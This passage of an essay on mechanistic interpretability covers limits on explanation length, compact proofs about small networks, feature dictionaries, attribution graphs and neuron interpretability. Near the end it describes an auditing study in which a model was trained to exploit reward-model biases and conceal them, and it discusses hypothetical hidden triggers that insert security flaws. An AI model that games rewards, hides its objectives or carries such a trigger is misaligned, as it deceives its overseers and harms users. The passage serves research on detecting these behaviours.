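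Approximate explanations are similar. Someone who only needs the plain rule for addition can leave out the list of the model's errors, so the minimum length for an exact explanation no longer applies. But a claim that the model never does something still requires that list.

The requirement that the explanation work without the model is also strong. It suits cases where the developer won't give a regulator or customer the weights. An auditor inside the company already has the weights and needs only whatever makes them understandable. For a neuron with a clear function, that could be a single sentence. The paper's limit on the full package therefore doesn't limit the length of the notes such an auditor adds.

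### A limit that involves performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a different inequality that includes the model's performance. They call an explanation completely faithful only if a fixed program can compute from it, to any precision, the probability that the model gives each possible output. A model's weights and source code together satisfy this definition, though nobody could read them.

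Let Q(y | x) be the model's probability of answering input x with output y, and let e be a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on x, with |e| characters. L is the largest number of bits needed to store one character, and C(y | x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y when given x. Then for every x and y,

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds on average over real inputs and their correct outputs. The first term then becomes the model's expected prediction error, which is small if the model is good.

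This is because someone with the input and the explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode y in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and this code together are a program that prints y, so their total length can't be much less than C(y | x). The other logarithm covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

A model that performs a complex task well therefore can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness, explain the parts that matter and design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. Another option is to use a simpler model that people can explain completely, and accept worse performance.

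The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can always print y by quoting it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y. A 300-word reply has about 1,800 characters. Ignoring constants, the inequality can't require the explanation of the model's behaviour on that input to be longer than about 1,800 characters, and the minimum is lower still if the reply was hard to predict.

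Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. But this makes the minimum length for the whole model only about the largest of the minimums for single replies, not their sum. Their theorem therefore can't rule out a complete explanation of a chatbot that is no longer than its longest reply, though such an explanation almost certainly doesn't exist. The minimum could be higher where outputs are long, as with images, or if one counts the model's internal states as part of its output, as Suzuki and Wang allow.

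The limit in *Verifiable Explanations* builds up across inputs, because one package has to reproduce all of the listed behaviour. If a model has stored a million unrelated facts and the inputs cover all of them, the package has to contain them all. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, each reply has its own limit, which may be one fact long. But Suzuki and Wang also cover models that choose at random among possible outputs, and they show how the limit depends on performance.

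Neither paper settles whether a long list of readable parts is good enough. Suzuki and Wang assume that an excessively long explanation can't be interpretable. They calculate that a person reading day and night can read about 4 billion bits a year, so even a model with a billion 16-bit parameters would take four years. They also argue that a long explanation with an obvious pattern would have a short equivalent. Both points are correct if one person has to read everything, but the local comprehensibility standard doesn't require that.

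## Whether shorter proofs need more understanding

If we measure an explanation's length by the work of checking it, as Gross proposes, the compression view predicts that people who understand how a network works should be able to prove that it works with less computation than people who don't. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on networks so small that a computer can also check every possible input.

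### The largest of four numbers

Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. There are 64^4 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, which got 99.92% of sequences right on average. Each is a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each position gets and copies information from it.

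The method is simple. The head gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 12, 50, 7 and 31, it puts nearly all its weight on the 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number past the head to the output.

A proof in this setting guarantees that a network gets at least a certain share of sequences right. The first part is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any network of this type, never returns a figure above the network's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on a particular network. The argument is short compared with the program's calculations, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs.

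In a proof, the program has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate. Researchers often test an explanation by replacing the parts of the model it ignores with zeros or averages and checking whether the model still works. A proof in effect replaces those parts with the most damaging values they could have.

A proof can be short without any understanding of the model. Gross told Filan that one can run the model on half the inputs and count the rest as errors, which guarantees an accuracy of about 50%. Understanding has helped only if a proof guarantees a higher accuracy for the same amount of work.

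### Three proofs

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and uses no understanding at all.

The work in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The proof relies on the network getting its answer by attending to one position, so the other numbers can only interfere. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of interfering numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them would alone. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, the proof therefore only needs to check sequences made from 50, 31 and 12, or from 50, 31 and 7. Order hardly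 matters, so the proof also assumes the worst order each time.

This makes the proof about four million times shorter. By the paper's count, the same number of operations would run the network on only about four sequences, so 95.3% is far above what anyone could guarantee without understanding the network. The guarantee is still loose, because it leaves about 790,000 sequences as possible errors, while the average network gets about 13,000 wrong.

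The sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. It uses the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. If the largest number is far enough above the others, their exact values don't matter, so the proof treats them as one group and assumes the worst member. The necessary gap is usually between 1 and 5. The proof doesn't cover sequences with a smaller gap, which are about 7% of the total.

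Half of the remaining guarantee depends on a trick with averages. Suppose a score is the sum of f(x, y) and g(y, z), and the proof can only afford to consider two of the three variables at a time. It could find the lowest value of each part and add them, but the two lowest values may need different values of y. If y runs from 0 to 10, f is y and g is −y, the sum is always 0, but the separate minimums add up to −10. Moving the average of g over z into the first part avoids this:

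min (f + g) ≥ min over x, y of (f + average of g) + min over y, z of (g − average of g)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct answer. The inequality always holds, but it only helps when g barely changes with z, so researchers have to understand the network well enough to know which components barely vary, and in which direction. The trick raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with almost no extra computation.

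Shorter proofs save much more computation when inputs are longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the number used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

### How much understanding the savings used

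Gross and colleagues measure the understanding in a proof by its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the structure that the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64^4 sequences, which is 2^30 values, or about a billion. The cubic proof needs only three tables of 64 by 64 values and two of 4 by 64, for a total of 12,800 values, or roughly 2^14.

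Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. That fits the prediction, but some of the correlation comes from how the measure is defined. Unexplained dimensions are the values that a proof has to go through one by one, so a proof with fewer of them needs fewer steps.

Nearly all of the reduction in both length and unexplained dimensions also comes from a single step, from brute force to the cubic proof. That step requires very little knowledge of the trained network. Gross told Filan that one only has to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, not that this number is the largest. Much of the reduction comes from the argument about mixtures, which applies to any network with this design, whatever its weights. So Gross may be right that a reasonably short proof requires understanding, but a little understanding can be enough to make a proof much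 shorter.

The shorter proofs provide less evidence about the link between proof length and understanding than one would expect from their number. They all take between 2^21 and 2^22 operations, so they barely differ in length, while their guarantees range from 70% to almost nothing. Some use methods whose operation count would grow more slowly with network size, but this network is too small for that to make a visible difference.

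Across all the proofs, more understanding went with weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues think this is because a more compressed account usually loses more detail, even when the compression is good. Among proofs of the same kind, though, a more faithful explanation gave a stronger guarantee. For example, some proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern. The closer a network's table was to a single pattern, the stronger the guarantee, and in the clearest case this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that understanding lets a short proof keep more of its guarantee, but not that the shortest proof reflects the best explanation.

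A short proof also doesn't require every part to be understandable. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% even though nobody has interpreted its 12,800 values. But the gaps in understanding did matter when the researchers tried to go further. They could not find a computationally efficient way to check the table that governs copying, and they had no detailed account of how the weights produce it.

### Small errors that might add up

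The main obstacle was the part of the network that seemed to do nothing. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and its dominant pattern is that larger numbers get higher scores. By a standard measure of strength, this pattern averages about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices, the remainder looked like noise.

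In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the four remainders together changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. This error is harmless, because a step of one between two numbers changes the score by about 7. But the shortest proofs are meant to avoid multiplying the matrices out. Without that multiplication, a proof can use only a rough bound on the size of each remainder, and has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way.

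The usable method that needed the least computation gave a limit of 97 instead of 1.85, and a cruder one gave 2,732. With a limit of 97, the proof has to allow for the network attending more to a 40 than to a 53. The guaranteed accuracy for the same network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

That result is for four matrices in one layer. If each further component only tripled the overestimate, ten more would multiply it by about 59,000, and the guarantee would be only that accuracy is at least 0%. Larger networks also have neurons between the matrices, so there is no single product to calculate. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

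A remainder can look like random noise and still have structure, so it may not cancel out as much as random values would. The researchers tested this by replacing the four remainders with random values drawn from the same distribution. The largest error then averaged 1.31. The real largest error was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, which is too far to be chance, though the difference is harmless here. They think the network tolerates larger errors among large numbers because a large maximum is usually further from the next number down.

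Gross told Filan about projects that retrain networks to suppress this noise and make proofs easier. One could also check a random sample of the entries and accept a guarantee that is very probably, but not certainly, true. Gross liked this idea but had not worked out the details.

### Modular addition and shuffles

The networks that find the largest number have no layer of neurons, which Gross considers the hardest part of a network to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that do have one and that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the 512-neuron layer, but they could confirm what the layer did only by trying every input, which is no shorter than a brute-force proof.

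Yip and colleagues found that the layer estimates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round a circle, from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Nobody has to run the network on all the inputs to see this, because the formula covers them all at once. What remains is to limit the difference between the rectangles and the true area, which takes an amount of work proportional to the number of neurons.

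In the main network the actual error was between 3% and 5% of the typical area, but the proof could only establish an upper limit of 48% to 70%. The researchers know that neighbouring rectangles partly cancel one another's errors, but not how to calculate the cancellation without much computation. Any limit below 100% counts as informative, so the explanation did shorten the proof. However, the limit applies to one step of the calculation and doesn't guarantee the network's accuracy.

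This result is stronger evidence than the step from brute force to the cubic proof that shorter proofs need more understanding. The earlier accounts of modular addition were correct but incomplete. They left the layer as a black box, and any proof that did so had to try every input.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compared rival explanations of the same networks. The networks receive two shuffles of five objects and have to output the single shuffle, out of 120 possible, that has the same effect as doing one after the other. One earlier group of researchers had concluded that the networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them, and another that the neurons respond to families of related shuffles.

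Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations. In an ideal version of the network, the score of a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. If the ideal network gets one pair of shuffles right, it must get all 14,400 pairs right, so the proof runs the ideal network on only one pair. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network is from the ideal one.

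The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and the difference should grow with larger sets of shuffles. It gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and almost no guarantee for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks where it failed lacked the structure that the explanation requires. Among the 55 networks where they found no departure from that structure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A proof based on the families of shuffles gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

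The earlier researchers had tested that account by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. Proofs were a stricter test, and the team learned how incomplete its own explanation was when it failed to prove anything about some networks.

This is the strongest evidence for the link, since the networks and the task stay the same and only the explanation changes. But Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for both their own account and the rival one. They acknowledge that they may have made some of the rival's worst-case assumptions harsher than necessary, and that the rival account contains real observations. If compact proofs are used to score explanations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope, a good score is strong evidence for an explanation, but a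 bad score is weaker evidence against it, because there may be a better proof that nobody has found.

### Larger models

Some proofs about networks need no explanation of how the networks work. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification software to find circuits in small image-recognition networks. The software guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's for every image within a small distance of the given ones. All of the verified circuits met this condition, compared with between 10% and 47%, depending on the data set, of the circuits found by a standard method that checks only sample images. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but took between 3 and 50 minutes on average to find, while the standard method took less than a second.

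Proving these guarantees didn't require anyone to know what any part of the circuits does. This doesn't contradict Gross's claim, which is about short proofs of a network's behaviour on all its inputs, because these guarantees hold only near the chosen images. But it does mean that a proof about a model doesn't by itself show that anyone understands the model. Hadad and colleagues say that verification software is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

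For language models, Gross planned to base a feature-by-feature proof on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a model's layers at once. Gross told Filan in 2025 that the guarantees would almost certainly be empty unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. A dictionary that large would come close to memorising the data, which the compression view was meant to rule out.

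So the plan was to stop short of a full proof. Gross wanted to ignore the errors that build up from layer to layer, calculate how much error each interaction between features would add, and then study the interactions that would add the most. One test would compare a model before and after researchers trained it to misbehave on rare inputs, to see which interactions had changed.

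## Whether understanding the parts adds up to understanding the model

Checking a model's features one at a time amounts to checking the model only if four things are true:

- The model's computation divides into elementary features.
- A single list can contain all of them.
- Each feature means the same thing in every context.
- The features interact in few enough ways for someone to follow.

Olah's comparison between features and the variables in a program relies on all four. Researchers have good evidence for a much weaker claim, that many features exist and that people can understand them. A list of 30 million understandable features could still fail to explain the model they came from.

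### Knowledge without a feature

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks there is strong evidence that networks represent many things as directions in their activations. Smith distinguishes this from the stronger claim, which researchers often confuse with it, that networks represent everything they use this way. If the stronger claim were true and people could understand each direction in isolation, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. This is the strong feature hypothesis, and Smith thinks it is probably false.

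Smith's main reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without containing any explicit statement of it. A chess player might look up the rule for moving a knight, or might have a collection of habits that produce legal knight moves. Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that searches through possible continuations of a chess game. Suppose it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions. Some variable records the choice, but there may be no part of the system that represents the reasons for it. Smith would be surprised to find such a literal search inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that implicit knowledge is possible.

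Goals might work the same way. Organisms often behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, but they do it through many separate behaviours, and nothing inside a bacterium, for example, represents that aim. If a model could deceive people in a similar way, a complete and accurate list of its features might contain no feature for deception. An auditor could not then investigate the deception by finding deception features and following their connections.

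This also affects how researchers judge whether a list of features is complete. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million in their largest dictionary. As Smith understands it, a key reason for such guesses is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. But that implies features are missing only if a model must have a feature for everything it knows. If some knowledge takes another form, researchers could keep enlarging the dictionary without ever capturing it.

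Smith also doubts that people can understand every feature in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a clear role but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a counter, someone reading the texts that activate it would struggle to work out what it was.

A correct label can leave out much of what a feature does. If a feature is labelled "Arabic", it might respond only to the alphabet or also to the grammar, and these two kinds of feature could behave differently on Arabic written in Latin letters. While studying grammar in small models, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the rest of the network uses it, which may vary with context.

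None of this shows how much of a real model's knowledge lacks explicit features. Smith works with SAEs and thinks they can be perfectly useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour. The argument is a problem for a plan to check every feature, because that plan depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which nobody has shown to be true.

It seems that tacit knowledge must still be somewhere in the weights, so a list of circuits would include it. Smith suggests that circuits may be more fundamental than features. But then the auditor has to understand the circuits directly, and a complete list of features may not help much.

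### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Bushnaq has a different objection, which applies even if every feature is a direction with a clear meaning. Suppose a model stores features for 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension corresponds to an attribute such as size, furriness or tail length. "Elephant" is then both a feature and a particular combination of 50 attribute values.

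Some of the model's circuits use the directions for individual animals, such as one that might store a fact about elephants and respond to the elephant direction. Other circuits use attributes such as furriness or size. One might connect a furry animal in the room with a possible problem for people with allergies, and those that use size might also process the sizes of houses or economies.

A researcher who wants to write the activations as a sum of features has to choose between two lists:

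activations = sum over 1,000 animals = sum over 50 attributes

With the list of animals, the circuit for the elephant fact has one connection and is easy to understand. But a circuit that uses size has small connections to all 1,000 animals, and these only make sense together. With the list of attributes, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has 50 connections.

Combining the lists doesn't help. Each list already sums to the activations, so the combined list sums to twice the activations. The researcher could halve every entry, but then the elephant circuit would appear to get half its input from "elephant" and half from the 50 attributes, and the size circuit would appear to get half from "size" and half from whichever animals were active. Both circuits would seem to depend on many directions, although each depends on only one.

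Some commenters objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only combinations of them. In this model, nothing distinguishes an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes, so the model doesn't represent elephants separately from their attributes. A good dictionary should list "red" and "triangle" separately instead of "red triangle", so it should likewise list the 50 attributes instead of the animals.

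Bushnaq replied that calling the attributes the basic units doesn't make the model easier to understand. Circuits respond specifically to some combinations of attributes, and anyone who looks only at the attributes will have trouble recognising those circuits. Every feature is also a combination of neuron activations, but Bushnaq didn't think that describing a network neuron by neuron would help researchers much. Bushnaq also suggested giving each animal its own label in 50 extra dimensions, and expected the same problem to arise, but had not checked this carefully.

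The commenters seem right that 50 attributes are enough to describe the activations. But enumerative safety depends on what the circuits do, and Bushnaq has the better argument about that. Suppose the model has a hidden trigger that responds to elephants. If the circuit is described in terms of the attributes, the trigger has 50 connections, each supplying about 2% of its input on average. An auditor who ignored weak connections to make the circuit readable could easily miss the trigger.

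This is a thought experiment, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models often work this way, because different circuits have little reason to share one set of features. The proposed remedy is to decompose the weights to find the circuits first, then see which directions each circuit reads and writes. That would reveal both the animals and the attributes. Another commenter suggested describing each text in whichever terms are shortest, so that an ordinary rabbit is just "rabbit" and an unusually cute one is "rabbit" plus "cute". This would give up the single fixed list.

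### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

Even a complete list of accurately labelled features might not reveal a dangerous computation. For example, a programming model might have one feature for the current year, one for software that controls power grids and one for a common security flaw. All three are useful, since the model needs to recognise the flaw to warn people about it. But if the weights combine these features so that the model writes the flaw into power-grid software after a certain year, an auditor who read the three entries would find nothing wrong.

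Testing features one at a time can miss effects that appear only when features occur together, because many neurons respond strongly only when their total input is large enough. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 1 to activate and two features supply 0.6 each. Neither feature activates the neuron alone, but together they do. Testing features separately would reveal more if they only added their separate effects, as independent additivity requires of an explanation.

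The number of feature combinations grows much faster than the list of features. With n features, there are about n²/2 pairs and n³/6 groups of three. Doubling the list doubles the entries to read, but it creates about four times as many pairs and eight times as many groups of three. A list of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs.

Checking pairs of features is much easier because most features are inactive at any given moment. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 235 of the 30 million features in its dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active on an average token. That leaves about 27,500 pairs, which a computer can check easily. But a different text activates a different set of features, and there are around 10^1,300 ways to choose 235 features from 30 million, far more than the roughly 10^600 possible texts of 128 tokens.

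Most of these combinations never occur, and many that do will have no interesting effect. But listing features was meant to avoid checking every input, and it does so only if an auditor can dismiss nearly all the combinations without looking at them.

Bushnaq also argues that someone can understand every function in a well-commented program and still be unable to predict what it will do if it runs for a year. A language model produces one token at a time and then continues from what it has written. Bushnaq suspects that goals appear only over many such steps, so researchers may need a second stage of work after they understand the individual steps.

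### What attribution graphs recover

The best-known attempt to trace how features interact is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model produces one token in response to one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and later ones. They replace the model's neurons with these features. For the chosen prompt, they then add error terms that make the replacement match the original model exactly, and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

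With these parts fixed, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is

effect = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can trace an answer back through the features to the words of the prompt. They then suppress or activate some features in the original model to test whether the graph is right.

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

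The researchers also asked the model to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This was good evidence that the model planned its rhyme, though the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

Arora and colleagues have since traced circuits made of neurons, without using a substitute model. They found that about 100 neurons can control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

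Researchers can recover real interactions between parts, and sometimes the result is surprisingly clear. But Lindsey and colleagues estimated that a graph gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and stressed that this was hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the size of the graphs. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, and tens of thousands often remain after the researchers remove the less important ones. They measure what remains with a completeness score, which is 1 if features account for all of the input to the most important parts of the graph. For one token of the answer to a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58. A person could probably follow 27 nodes, but would miss much of the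 computation.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out some of the most interesting steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that marked B as the correct option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Explaining attention means considering pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it, so the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of features.

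The graphs also normally omit inactive features, which can matter just as much as active ones. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. The model may invent an answer because one of these features failed to activate. Researchers can find such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they have to suspect the mechanism first. Otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

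An account of the whole model would need connections that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues came close to this for two-digit addition, where they could test all 10,000 sums. Most connections between the relevant features made sense. Elsewhere they generally found the connections hard to understand, partly because largely unrelated features can still have weights between them.

Addition was also useful for checking labels. The researchers had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They noticed the mistake only when they could see the feature's activity on every addition problem. They point out that such mistakes must be a much worse problem for dozens of slightly different refusal features, because nobody can list all the cases.

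Larger dictionaries do not solve these problems and may make some of them worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. To get a readable graph, they often had to group related features by hand, which is laborious and probably loses information.

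The graphs predicted fairly well which features would affect which others, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the effect of deleting a feature. Predictions about a change in the activations were reasonably close one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, as errors did in the proofs about small networks. Larger dictionaries reproduced the activations better but predicted the size of the effects less accurately, so a more accurate list of parts did not give a more accurate account of how they interact.

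### Cleaner parts

Some of these difficulties come from replacing the model's neurons with learned features. If the neurons are already understandable, researchers can study the model itself. The evidence that neurons are understandable has become much stronger in the past few months.

Cammarata found that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. These estimates are preliminary and depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. In smaller samples that Cammarata studied more closely, about 97% of the neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures when only their strong activations counted.

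Some neurons seemed confusing only because the tools for studying them were poor. One neuron for the Titanic appeared to have several unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also trained versions of the image network InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

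This helps anyone who wants to interpret a model, although it doesn't quite give each part one meaning. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why its uses belong together, but an auditor still needs a label that covers all of them.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by what they contribute to the output, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This result and the finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once support the assumption that parts keep their meaning, at least in what they contribute to the output. The inputs that activate a neuron can still vary. For example, one neuron promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel.

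Their results on facts are more mixed evidence for the feature-list view. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore read the fact, but would have to find it in a combination of neurons and might not see it in any single entry. This is roughly what Smith's argument implies, although the parts are clearer than Smith's examples suggest.

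Neurons would also avoid part of Bushnaq's problem. A neuron that responds to elephants and another that responds to size can both be on the list, because their inputs don't have to add up to the activations. But the connections could still be complicated. If 50 earlier neurons each write one attribute, the elephant neuron has 50 inputs, even if its meaning is clear.

The results for neurons also conflict with an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that their learned features did substantially better than neurons at the same levels of interpretability. They zeroed every activation below a threshold, which would also have removed any strongly negative ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations. Removing the negative activations may explain some of the disagreement, but the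 two groups also studied different models.

Even when each neuron is understandable, the number of possible interactions between neurons can be very large. inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of the original, while the largest needs about 286,000. The number of possible pairs therefore grows more than 400-fold, from about 98 million to 41 billion. The number of neurons needed grew much less in some other families, such as Granite, where the larger model needed 1.4 times as many. If 1% of the neurons' contributions in the largest Gemma model mixed two unrelated concepts, that would be nearly 3,000 mixed contributions on every token.

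The circuit of about 100 neurons for verb agreement is compatible with these figures because it controls only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, while inneratom-ai counted the neurons needed to preserve the whole prediction. A model can have many small, readable circuits and still be too complicated for anyone to follow them all at once.

### How much performance survives

If a set of parts explains a model, a version built only from those parts should perform about as well. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model by replacing the neurons in every layer with their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because they used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, and because errors in early layers affect all the later ones.

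Another common measure, the share of performance recovered, makes SAEs look better but can mislead. In an example from a discussion of Bushnaq's estimates, a model has a prediction error of 2. Erasing the activations at one layer raises the error to 13, while replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction raises it only to 3. The SAE has recovered 91% of the lost performance, yet a model with an error of 3 is far worse than one with an error of 2. The best result Bushnaq knew of in 2024 was a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, which left the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

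Parameter decomposition has a similar problem. When a small model used only the pieces that VPD marked as needed, its prediction error was about the same as it had been a tenth of the way through training.

Neurons do better here because a model with all its neurons is the original model, so researchers lose performance only when they ignore some of the activity. Tigges and colleagues raised the prediction error by only 2.9% when they silenced most of the neurons in the expert blocks, but they kept a shared block fully active. inneratom-ai calculated that they kept about 18% of the active neurons when that block is included, though ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12%.

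All of these are averages, and a method can do much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and oddly placed capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The model refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

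## Finding a problem that is present

At least four uses of interpretability require only a claim that something is present in a model: discovering a hidden objective, flagging a known kind of thought while the model is in use, tracing a bad output to its cause, and changing a behaviour.

### A model with a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model learned it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. The developers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes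 with chocolate and, more harmfully, an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The developers then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor who noticed the chocolate had found only a symptom. To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

Three of the four teams succeeded, according to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, without access to its training data or internals. SAE features led auditors to the invented documents, sometimes after searching the training data by meaning had failed. In other cases the search worked about as well. Talking to the model also helped, since the model was more likely to reveal the objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation.

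Later work suggests that the features served largely as an index to the training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent play the same game, and it won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, such agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. An index is useful if the auditor has the training data and the cause of the problem is in it, but less so if the cause is very rare there or if the model pieced its objective together from many documents.

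The winning teams needed to find one concept and its link to the odd behaviours, and they could confirm it by reading the documents. They didn't need to know how Haiku writes a recipe. The length of the explanation didn't matter, although a shorter list of features would have been quicker to search.

### Flagging harmful requests

Developers often know in advance what they want to catch, such as a user's intention to cause harm. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE features are good for this kind of detection by comparing them with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

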